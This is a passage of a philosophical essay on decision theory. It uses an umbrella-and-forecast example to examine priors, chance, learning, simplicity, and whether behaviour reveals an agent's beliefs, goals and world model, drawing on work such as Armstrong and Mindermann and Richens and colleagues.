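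Suppose it rains on half of all days and the forecast is right 80% of the time. Always taking the umbrella is admissible and loses 0.5 a day on average. An agent that follows the forecast, but does the opposite on one day in twenty chosen at random, loses 0.23. Always following the forecast loses 0.2 and dominates this agent's policy, which is still much better than always taking the umbrella.

The essay favours methods that pick a policy for the agent, such as Wald's worst-case rule and online learning. In online learning, an agent sees what several advisers recommend before it acts. Over time, it can do almost as well as the best adviser, whatever data it receives. If the agent treated the four umbrella policies as its advisers, it would eventually do about as well as an agent that always followed the forecast, without choosing a prior over forecasts and weather.

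One commenter replied that Bayesianism is meant to be a background theory rather than a toolbox, and that when some other method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. But if the prior is over pairs of worlds and observations, policies that fail have a Bayesian explanation too. A defender who wants to distinguish the policies that work from those that fail has to restrict the priors.

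### Known chances

One restriction ties an agent's probabilities to objective chances, such as the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour. The philosopher David Lewis (1980) proposed it in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* and called it the *Principal Principle*. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) gives it as a formula:

P₀(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

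Here P₀ stands for the agent's probabilities before it has any evidence, A is any proposition, and E is any further evidence that is *admissible*, which roughly means that it bears on A only through A's chance. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a reliable crystal ball that shows a coin landing heads. Somebody who has seen this should expect heads, even if the chance of heads is 0.5, so the evidence is inadmissible. (Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant.)

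Suppose the agent knows that the forecast has an 80% chance of being right in both Rain and Dry. If p is the prior probability of rain, the four pairs of weather and forecast, in the order of the earlier tables, must have probabilities of 0.8p, 0.2p, 0.2(1 − p) and 0.8(1 − p). This reduces the free numbers from three to one, the same as in the original problem with two worlds, so again no permitted prior justifies reversal.

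Lewis's principle does not fix p. The Principle of Indifference would set it to 0.5, but Lewis's principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference, as the title of the 2017 piece states. So an agent that is nearly certain of rain can still ignore the forecast and always take the umbrella.

The larger difficulty is that the agent has to know the chances. Lewis describes somebody who is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, although it has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses and similar coins do so about 90% of the time. According to the principle, this person should still give heads a probability of 0.5. Similarly, an agent that is sure the forecast has only a 20% chance of being right can obey the principle and reverse every forecast, however many come true.

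The notes *Lewis on chance* list a further requirement, Regularity, that reasonable initial probabilities are zero only for impossible propositions. This stops an agent from starting out completely sure, but not nearly sure. Suppose it gives weight w to the theory that a forecast has a 0.8 chance of being right, and the rest to the theory that the chance is 0.2. Its probability that the next forecast is right is then 0.2 + 0.6w. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, reversing the forecast is best whenever w is below 0.5. The agent can no longer choose the likelihoods directly, but it can still choose the weights of theories about them, unless somebody can settle which theory is true, as experimenters try to do when they state the odds.

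### Letting the evidence correct the prior

Most people judge a forecaster by its record. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the forecast has the same unknown chance θ of being right every day, whatever the weather. The *Beta distributions* are a convenient family of priors for θ. Under Beta(a, b), the average value of θ is a/(a + b). Each correct forecast adds 1 to a, and each wrong one adds 1 to b.

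An agent that starts with Beta(1, 4) behaves as if it had seen one correct forecast and four wrong ones. It expects the next forecast to be right with probability 0.2, so it assumes the opposite of what is forecast. If 80 of the next 100 forecasts are right, its distribution becomes Beta(81, 24), the probability rises to 81/105, or about 0.77, and the agent follows the forecast. It switches as soon as the correct forecasts it has observed outnumber the wrong ones by more than three, which takes about a week if 80% are correct.

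Beta(100, 400) also has an average of 0.2, but it changes much more slowly with evidence. After the same 100 forecasts, the probability is only 180/600 = 0.3, so the agent keeps reversing. It stops only once correct forecasts outnumber incorrect ones by more than 300, which takes about 500 days. For any number of days, some Beta prior keeps the agent reversing throughout, so learning rules out persistent reversal only if we also limit how slowly the prior may change with evidence.

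Beta priors also assume that the forecast's accuracy never changes. Suppose one theory says that forecasts are right 80% of the time, and a second says that they are right 80% of the time for 100 days and 20% of the time after that. Both give the same probability to every possible record of the first 100 days. An agent that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the second theory therefore still has those odds on the morning of day 101, and acts as if the opposite had been forecast. Evidence failed to correct the dogmatic prior for the same reason, except that there the theories differed about actions the agent never took.

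The agent starts to get evidence about this break on day 101, so to stay wrong for ever it must keep expecting a new one. For simplicity, suppose forecasts are always right before the break and always wrong from then on. The agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a break on day 1, 2/9 to a break on day 2, 2/27 to a break on day 3, and so on. After any number of correct forecasts, it still thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the next one will be wrong. If the break never comes, it reverses every forecast and is wrong every day.

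These probabilities already add up to 1, so the agent gives zero probability to the forecast always being right. If it gave that possibility a probability of one in a million and scaled down the others, it would start following the forecast after twelve correct forecasts in a row.

### When do opinions merge?

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. Suppose an agent has the prior P, and the data come from a process with probabilities Q. The theorem requires *absolute continuity*, which means that any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the agent's probabilities for the entire future then approach those of Q as the data accumulate, with probability 1 under Q. If P and Q are the priors of two agents who see the same data, and each prior is absolutely continuous with respect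 to the other, both agents expect their opinions to merge.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement about which events are possible. These events include facts about infinite sequences, so the condition is stronger than agreement about which finite records are possible. For example, an agent that is certain that θ is 0.2 gives every finite record of forecasts a positive probability. But if θ is actually 0.8, then 80% of forecasts are certain to be right in the long run, and the agent gives that event zero probability. This agent never learns, even though a rule that every finite record must have positive probability would allow its prior.

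Agents that start with Beta(1, 4) and Beta(4, 1) priors agree about which events are possible. They first predict 0.2 and 0.8. After 80 correct forecasts out of 100, they predict 0.77 and 0.80.

An agent's predictions can become accurate even when the theorem's condition fails. If θ is exactly 0.8, the Beta(1, 4) agent fails the condition because it spreads its probability over a continuum and gives none to any exact value. Its prediction for the next day still approaches 0.8. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies this weaker kind of merging, which concerns only the near future and allows occasional exceptions. The paper shows that it can occur without absolute continuity, for instance when the prior is spread out around the true process.

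Neither kind of merging is guaranteed to happen within a fixed number of observations. The Beta(100, 400) agent will also agree with the others eventually, but until then it will leave its umbrella at home even after many correct forecasts of rain.

### Preferring simple theories

A break on day 101 seems contrived, so a natural response is to give less weight to complicated theories. The *description length* of a theory is the number of bits in its shortest description in a chosen language, usually a programming language. A simplicity prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit, as AIXI's standard prior does for environments.

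We can also measure in bits how well a theory fits a record. If the theory gives the record probability q, encoding the record using the theory takes −log₂ q bits. If we add the theory's length to this and rank theories from the smallest total to the largest, we get the same order as Bayes' theorem gives with a simplicity prior. The table compares theories of a record in which 80 of 100 forecasts were right, leaving out the bits that all the descriptions share.

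| Theory | Extra bits for the theory | Bits for the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Right except on 20 listed days | about 76 | 0 | about 76 |
| Right 80% of the time for 100 days, then 20% | about 7 | 72 | about 79 |
| Right half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Right 20% of the time | 0 | 192 | 192 |

Specifying the day of the break takes about 7 bits, so this prior favours the unbroken pattern by about 2⁷, or 128 to 1. An agent with this prior follows the forecast on day 101 because the unbroken pattern is simpler, though the record alone couldn't settle whether to follow it.

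However, a preference for simplicity gives the agent no reason to follow the forecast rather than reverse it before there is any record, because "right 80% of the time" and "right 20% of the time" are equally long. Only the record separates these two theories, by 120 bits.

Which theory needs the extra 7 bits also depends on the language. A language could lack the basic word "right" and instead have "apt", which describes a forecast that matches the weather on or before day 100, or fails to match it after day 100. In that language, the theory with the break becomes "apt 80% of the time". The unbroken theory becomes "apt 80% of the time for 100 days, then 20%", and now it needs the extra 7 bits. The odds are then 128 to 1 in favour of the theory with the break, so the agent reverses the forecast on day 101. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in the 1950s with the invented colours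 "grue" and "bleen".

As with AIXI's choice of machine, changing the language changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, though that number may be large. But no language can describe every possible break briefly, because there are only finitely many short descriptions. So a strange language can mislead the agent about some breaks, but it can't mislead the agent about a new break every day forever.

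### Can the data do without a preference among theories?

Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) argue in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference* that an agent can't learn from the data alone, which it might prefer to do if simplicity depends on the choice of language. In their example, the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ fits the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and predicts 16 as the next term, but a polynomial of degree four also fits and predicts 7. The data don't favour either formula, so an agent that prefers the first must be using a standard it had before it saw the data.

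In this model, the agent predicts a 0 or a 1 in each period, which can stand for the forecast being wrong or right. The world follows a fixed rule. The agent knows a countable list of theories that includes this rule and is rich enough to fit every finite record. So after any record, some of the theories that fit it perfectly will predict a 1 next, and others will predict a 0. An agent that judges theories only by fit, without favouring either group, will always be right half the time, however much computing power it has.

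Now suppose the agent ranks the theories in advance and always uses the highest-ranked one that still fits the data. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that it eventually makes only correct predictions, provided that for every theory, only finitely many others rank as high or higher. After a finite time, the data then rule out every false theory ranked ahead of the true one, except any that make the same predictions.

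The condition does exclude some rankings. One of the paper's examples is a ranking of theories by how early they predict a 1. If the world produces only 0s, infinitely many theories rank ahead of the true one, so the agent predicts a 1 in every period and is always wrong. The agent that expected a break every day had the same problem, because infinitely many dates came ahead of "never".

Relying on fit is worse when the world is noisy, because it leads to *overfitting*, treating accidents in the data as part of the pattern. If forecasts are right 80% of the time, the true theory soon makes mistakes, while a theory such as "right except on 20 listed days" fits the record perfectly. An agent that always chooses the best fit therefore rejects the true theory and keeps switching between theories that fit by chance.

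Gilboa and Samuelson show that the agent should accept a somewhat worse fit and choose the highest-ranked theory that has fitted well enough for a long time. The long record matters because, in another of their examples, each of a group of bad theories predicts well while the agent isn't using it and badly once the agent is. With the right tolerance and enough patience, the agent's predictions are right nearly 80% of the time, the highest rate possible here.

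This is a good argument for having some preference among theories, but a weak one for preferring simple theories, because any ranking that meets the condition works in the long run. An agent can rank a million theories about unreliable forecasts above all others and still meet the condition.

### Counting the prior and the utility together

Restricting the prior also leaves the utilities free. The agent in an earlier section had accurate, simple beliefs but reversed the forecast because it cared 16 times as much about a wrong choice when the forecast was wrong. We can limit this freedom by comparing the combined length of the prior and the utility function with the length of the policy.

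Suppose the forecast is a dial with 1,000 readings. A policy that assigns "take" or "leave" to the readings at random needs a table of 1,000 bits. Shah's utility function, which gives a point for doing whatever the policy does, has to contain that table, so this explanation is no shorter than the table itself. But if the likelihoods are already known, an agent that minimises its expected loss must use one of 1,001 thresholds, which takes about 10 bits to specify. Explaining such an agent's policy by a prior and a utility function therefore shortens the description by about 990 bits, which is possible for hardly any tables.

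A policy may also have a short mechanical description, such as "take the umbrella if the reading is above 437". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two kinds of description. It calls a system a *device* when describing it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when describing it by a goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A network that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

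Orseau and his co-authors give the device and agent descriptions a prior probability of 1/2 each and apply Bayes' theorem to the system's behaviour. In their experiments, the system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on its last move and what is in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion deterministic rules. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best move.

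| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

Running in circles maximises some utility function, but this comparison still counts heavily against describing it by a goal. However, the result depends on the list of goals, which contains only the four balloons. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. For that run, the device description was far better than the goal description when the agent had to keep a single goal, but far worse when its goal could change. The first row of the table could also have come out differently if "run in circles" had been on the list.

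With no limit on the goals or rules, description length has trouble separating agents from devices. A general programming language can express an interpreter that takes a goal and computes the best actions. Adding this interpreter turns any description of an agent into a description of a device that is longer by a fixed number of bits. However long we watch, the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed a limit set by that number. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time, which would give the interpreter a large penalty. But if agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty for the length of a goal.

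### Copies as short as the intended explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper obstacle. They wanted to infer what people want from what they do, while allowing for people's mistakes. They split a person into a *reward function*, which records what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. Many combinations lead to the same policy. Three of them are degenerate:

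- The planner produces this policy whatever the reward function is, and the person wants nothing.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the person gets a point for doing what the policy does.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the person loses a point for doing what the policy does.

The second pair is essentially Shah's construction. Armstrong and Mindermann show that in any reasonable language, all three pairs are within a small number of bits of the shortest planner and reward function that fit the policy. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy also provide a way to compute it, so they can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. The degenerate pairs add only a few simple operations to that description.

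In the dial example, the prior and utility function took 990 fewer bits to describe than a table of the policy. But the policy also has a shorter description than the table, which can include the threshold or even the calculation of expected loss. A reward of one point for "doing what minimises expected loss" therefore achieves nearly all of that saving and is only slightly longer than the intended explanation.

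The intended explanation may even be longer than the copies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention *anchoring*, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects how much people will pay for something. A realistic planner has to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a particular split into wants and mistakes contains information that isn't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since nobody has an exact definition of a reasonable split.

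Another problem doesn't involve copying. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner minimise the reversed function, the policy stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. Someone who follows the forecast may want to be well equipped for the weather and be good at it, or may want to be badly equipped and be perfectly incompetent at it. A helper who believed the second explanation would try to leave them badly equipped, for example by hiding their umbrella whenever it rained.

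Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding running time to program length, but a planner can recognise a copied policy and run it directly. Limiting only the length of the reward function allows the first degenerate pair, and limiting only the planner allows the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but other artificial pairs can split the complexity evenly.

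They conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone can't supply these. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One possible assumption concerns how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. She would call in either case, but her calculation would be different. To tell the two apart this way, we would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's confidence.

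Later work has made the assumptions more explicit without removing the need for them. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. If they are right, no simplicity measure can give a neutral answer. *Discovering agents* discusses a definition based on changes in the environment instead of description length. Under this definition, a system is an agent if its policy would adapt when its actions had different effects. If we changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

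This test can expose a simple copy. Somebody who gets a point for taking the umbrella after a forecast of "rain" should keep taking it after the forecasts become unreliable, while somebody who wants to stay dry should stop once they know the forecasts are unreliable. But a longer copy could list what the person would do in each environment, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching somebody in more environments does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity. The reversed explanation also passes the test, because a perfectly incompetent person who wants to get wet would adapt to every change exactly as a competent person who wants to stay dry would.

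## When does behaviour show that an agent has beliefs and goals?

Saying that an agent maximises expected utility can mean that we can describe its behaviour as maximising, for some probabilities and utilities. It can also mean that the agent has those probabilities and utilities inside it, in some form, and that they produce its behaviour. The theorems support only the first claim. People usually want the second, because beliefs and goals that produce an agent's behaviour should keep doing so in new situations.

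### Weights found afterwards

The comment about Nash bargaining under *Complete Class* was about the gap between these claims. The rule picks the division with the largest product of gains, and only then can we find weights that fit the outcome. Suppose Ann and Bob bargain twice. In the first bargain their gains add up to 10, and the rule gives them 5 each. In the second, Ann gets 40 if Bob gets nothing, and her gain falls by 4 for every unit he gains. The rule gives Ann 20 and Bob 5, because no other division has a product as high as 100.

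The first result maximises a weighted sum of the gains only if both gains count equally, and the second only if Bob's gains count four times as much as Ann's. Even with those weights, the sum doesn't single out Nash's division, since all the efficient divisions tie. An arbitrator who really added up weighted gains would use the same weights in both bargains. So we can sometimes expose a rationalisation by comparing choices across several problems. That leaves the question of what to conclude when an agent's choices fit one prior and one utility function in every problem.

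### Does the agent have the beliefs that fit?

Savage's theorem assigns a prior and a utility function to any agent whose preferences obey his axioms. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that these need not match the agent's actual beliefs and goals. We can represent an agent as having beliefs and goals it lacks, just as we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller.

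The main example is a version of Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. The blow leaves his preferences unchanged, so he still prefers a plan that keeps Irene Adler safe, even though he now wants her endangered and expects another plan to endanger her. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires because it derives them from his preferences alone.

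We can infer an agent's beliefs and goals from the representation only if we assume that it matches the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg call this assumption "Representation Accuracy" and argue that it is either unsupported or uninteresting. As a factual claim about ordinary people, it conflicts with the evidence. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One could reply that they enjoy a bargain more when it is a large share of the price. But if utility includes every habit and impulse, it is only the part of preference that belief doesn't account for. We could limit the claim to people who obey all the axioms, but psychologists have never studied such people, so there is no evidence about what goes on in their minds.

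Alternatively, we could define an agent's beliefs and desires as whatever the theorem assigns. Anyone who has beliefs in this sense maximises expected utility by definition, so telling them to do so is pointless. Most people have no beliefs in this sense, because they break the theorem's axioms.

A more modest conclusion is that we ought to act *as if* we maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think this concedes defeat, since it only requires our preferences to obey the axioms, which the argument assumed from the start. It also permits strange conduct. In their example, Jones assigns the highest expected utility to drinking the whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. He meets the as-if standard because his behaviour fits a puritan's utility function.

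Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems don't show that the constructed probabilities are anyone's degrees of belief. He would rather work in the opposite direction, starting with probabilities meant to be close to the truth and deriving from them what an agent should prefer.

### The behaviourist's reply

A behaviourist can object that if Holmes would protect Adler in every situation anyone could devise, it is hard to see what makes it true that he now wants her harmed. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this objection and reply that beliefs and desires are connected to much more than preference, including fear, anger, memory and perception. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. Holmes might gloat when he hears that Adler is in danger, even if he then goes to save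 her.

But a behaviourist can accept all of this. Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in a decision model behaviourally, as economists do. On this reading, "Holmes prefers the safe plan" describes a pattern in what he would choose. What he believes and wants is a separate question, which the pattern may help to answer. I find no conflict between this view and the Holmes example, because the view doesn't treat the theorem's output as a description of his mind.

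Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers to treat probabilities and utilities as psychologically real when the aim is to describe people, but holds that giving advice requires treating them as mere representations of preferences. Meacham and Weisberg claim nearly the opposite, that this second reading makes advice empty. The advice isn't empty for somebody who makes the usual choices in the Allais paradox, since they would have to change at least one of those choices to follow it. But we can give that advice by citing the axioms, without mentioning utilities.

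Philosophers also disagree about how far a pattern of choices can settle what somebody believes. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, reject an influential argument that an interpreter who knew every physical fact about an agent could work out what it believes, wants and means. The practical question is which choices give the most evidence about an agent's beliefs and goals.

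### Changing the cost of an umbrella

Suppose getting wet lowers the agent's utility by 1, carrying an umbrella on a dry day lowers it by c, and we can vary c. If the agent assigns rain probability p after a forecast of "rain", it expects to lose p by leaving the umbrella behind and (1 − p)c by taking it. So it takes the umbrella as long as c is below p/(1 − p), the odds of rain. An agent that thinks rain is 80% likely stops taking it when c passes 4, and one that thinks rain is 20% likely stops at 0.25.

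Varying c also distinguishes the three earlier agents, one of whom followed the forecast from habit, one to guard against the worst case, and one because of a prior of 0.4 for rain. The table shows what each does after a forecast of "rain" if the forecast is right 80% of the time.

| Cost of carrying it on a dry day | Habit | Prior of 0.4 | Guarding against the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes it | takes it | takes it |
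| 2 | takes it | takes it | takes it 5 times in 6 |
| 4 | takes it | leaves it | takes it 5 times in 8 |
| 10 | takes it | leaves it | takes it 5 times in 14 |

The second agent gives rain a probability of about 0.73 after the forecast, so it switches when c is about 2.7. The cautious agent randomises to keep its risks in Rain and Dry equal, and takes the umbrella less often as c rises. We can still find a prior that fits each row of its column, but the prior probability of rain has to be 1/3 when c is 2, 1/2 when c is 4 and 5/7 when c is 10. As with Nash's rule, the numbers that fit change with the problem, even though an agent's belief about the weather should not depend on how awkward umbrellas are to carry.

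This method works only if we know what the agent cares about. The earlier agent that minded a wrong choice 16 times as much when the forecast was also wrong thinks rain is 80% likely. But it stops at c = 0.25, where 0.2 × 16c equals 0.8, and so does the agent that thinks rain is 20% likely, so no value of c distinguishes the two.

### Numbers that are not probabilities

Even when we know the costs, the agent's internal numbers may not be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg give the function

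f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

which puts events in the same order as their probabilities. An agent that works with these scores gives rain a score of 3 where another gives it a probability of 0.8, and gives dry weather −0.75 instead of 0.2. The scores can be negative, have no upper limit and don't add up to 1. But f(p) + 1 equals p/(1 − p), so an agent that takes the umbrella whenever its score for rain plus 1 is above c makes exactly the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser.

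The philosopher Lyle Zynda responded to such cases in 2000 by treating the two descriptions as different notations for one state of mind. As Meacham and Weisberg present his view, only what all such descriptions share is real. The claim that the agent thinks rain is more likely than dry weather describes something real, but any claim about how much more likely the agent thinks it is describes only the notation.

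They object that this discards too much. People hesitate longer over which claim to stake a prize on when both are far-fetched than when one is far-fetched and the other is 2 + 2 = 4. The natural explanation is that the two far-fetched claims are closer in probability. Similarly, two agents that stop taking the umbrella at costs of 1.5 and 4 both think rain is the more likely outcome, yet they choose differently at every cost in between. Zynda could attribute this difference to how the agents turn beliefs into choices. Behaviour alone doesn't refute him, but beliefs explain much less on his view.

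### Agents that must succeed

A different approach is to assume that an agent succeeds at many tasks and ask what it must know. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) concludes that any agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data, however it was trained or built. For example, an agent that consults a barometer may do well without knowing whether the barometer affects the weather or the weather affects the barometer. But it needs to know this if it must also do well after somebody has tampered with the barometer.

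In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They define a *world model* as an approximation of the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and never randomises. Its goal may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between several such sequences.

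The agent doesn't have to be perfect or obey any axioms of rationality. It has to satisfy a *regret bound* for every such goal:

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × highest chance that any policy could achieve.

If δ is 0.5, for instance, the agent must succeed at least 30% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it pursues. In their illustration, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If it looks for an engineer, this suggests that a repair was not much more likely to succeed than the search.

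A simplified case shows how such choices can be used to estimate a probability. Suppose a lever opens a door 80% of the time. The agent must press a red or a blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. The best policy is to press blue when k is below 80 and red otherwise. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may choose the worse button when the two chances of success are close, but it must still press blue when k is 77 or less and red when k is 82 or more. An observer can therefore estimate the lever's probability of opening the door to within a few percentage points from the agent's choices.

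For a transition with true probability P, the general theorem guarantees that the error in the extracted model is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8 and n = 101, the error bound is about 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one with a δ of 0.5. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy still has an error of at most 0.18, which falls to 0.018 if n is 10,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent with n = 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

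The regret bound makes this theorem informative in a way that as-if results are not. Richens and colleagues note that we may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random and has learned nothing. In the lever example, an agent that expected the door to open 20% of the time would press red when k is 50 and have practically no chance of success, while pressing blue would almost certainly work. Its choices fit its own prior, but it fails the regret bound for any useful δ. If we instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, including the mistaken 20%, but only because we have assumed that the agent has a model.

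An agent can succeed at immediate goals without a model of the world. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal at every goal it must reach in a single step, whatever the value of a given transition probability, so we can't infer that value from its choices. We could learn more from the umbrella agent's single choices because we could vary the cost continuously. Here the agent either succeeds or fails, so we need goals with repeated steps to provide a scale.

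They also tested a simpler version of the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in small environments.

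### What the model does inside the agent

The theorem takes the agent's goals as given, so it can't show that an agent has goals of its own. It also doesn't show that the agent plans with a model, and Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes one. A huge table listing the right button for every goal and history would satisfy the assumptions. We could extract the lever's 80% from the table, but a system that just looked up the entries would never predict anything.

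In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem". According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, but a deterministic policy could take the same action in every state without modelling the system.

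Their theorem leaves open how much an agent must know when it can't see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such cases. An agent needs less knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new surroundings. For example, if a barometer reading and the air pressure always change together, the agent can plan for any goal from the probabilities alone. It needs to know which one causes the other only if somebody may interfere with one of them.

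### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores how goal-directed an agent is by how well a utility function predicts what it does. For each achievable average utility, the method finds the most random policy with that average. These policies serve as the utility function's predictions, and the agent's score depends on how well the best of them predicts its choices. The score is meant to capture how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident.

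Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, that the forecast is right 80% of the time, and that the goal is to be correctly equipped for the weather. The most random policies then follow the forecast with some fixed probability. The table shows how many bits the best of them saves per choice, compared with predicting by a coin toss.

| Policy | How often it follows the forecast | Bits saved |
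|---|---|---|
| Always follow the forecast | 100% | 1 |
| Follow it except on one day in twenty, at random | 95% | 0.71 |
| Always take the umbrella | 50% | 0 |
| Always reverse the forecast | 0% | 1 |

Always taking the umbrella scores zero because this goal doesn't help to predict it. Reversing the forecast gets the maximum score because the definition covers every achievable utility, including the lowest. The measure therefore detects that an agent's behaviour depends on the weather, but not whether the agent wants to be well or badly equipped. We also have to choose which goals to test. If we allowed Shah's utility function, which gives a point for whatever the policy does, it would predict the second-to-last policy perfectly too.

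*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The objection is serious if we want a single number for how agentic a system is, but less serious for narrower uses of the measure, such as comparing how well two stated goals predict the same system.

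Looking inside the agent doesn't avoid these problems entirely. The same paper argues that it is also hard to distinguish goals from other internal states. Researchers often train a second system, called a probe, to read facts about the world from a neural network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that it may then be unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, the probe or partly in both.

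Researchers can also change an agent's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes to match. If the umbrella agent stores a number for the forecast's reliability, we could change it from 0.8 to 0.2 and vary the cost again. When rain and dry weather are equally likely, the cost at which the agent stops taking the umbrella after a forecast of "rain" should fall from 4 to 0.25. This fall would be good evidence that the number works as a belief. An agent that follows forecasts from habit might have no such number to change.
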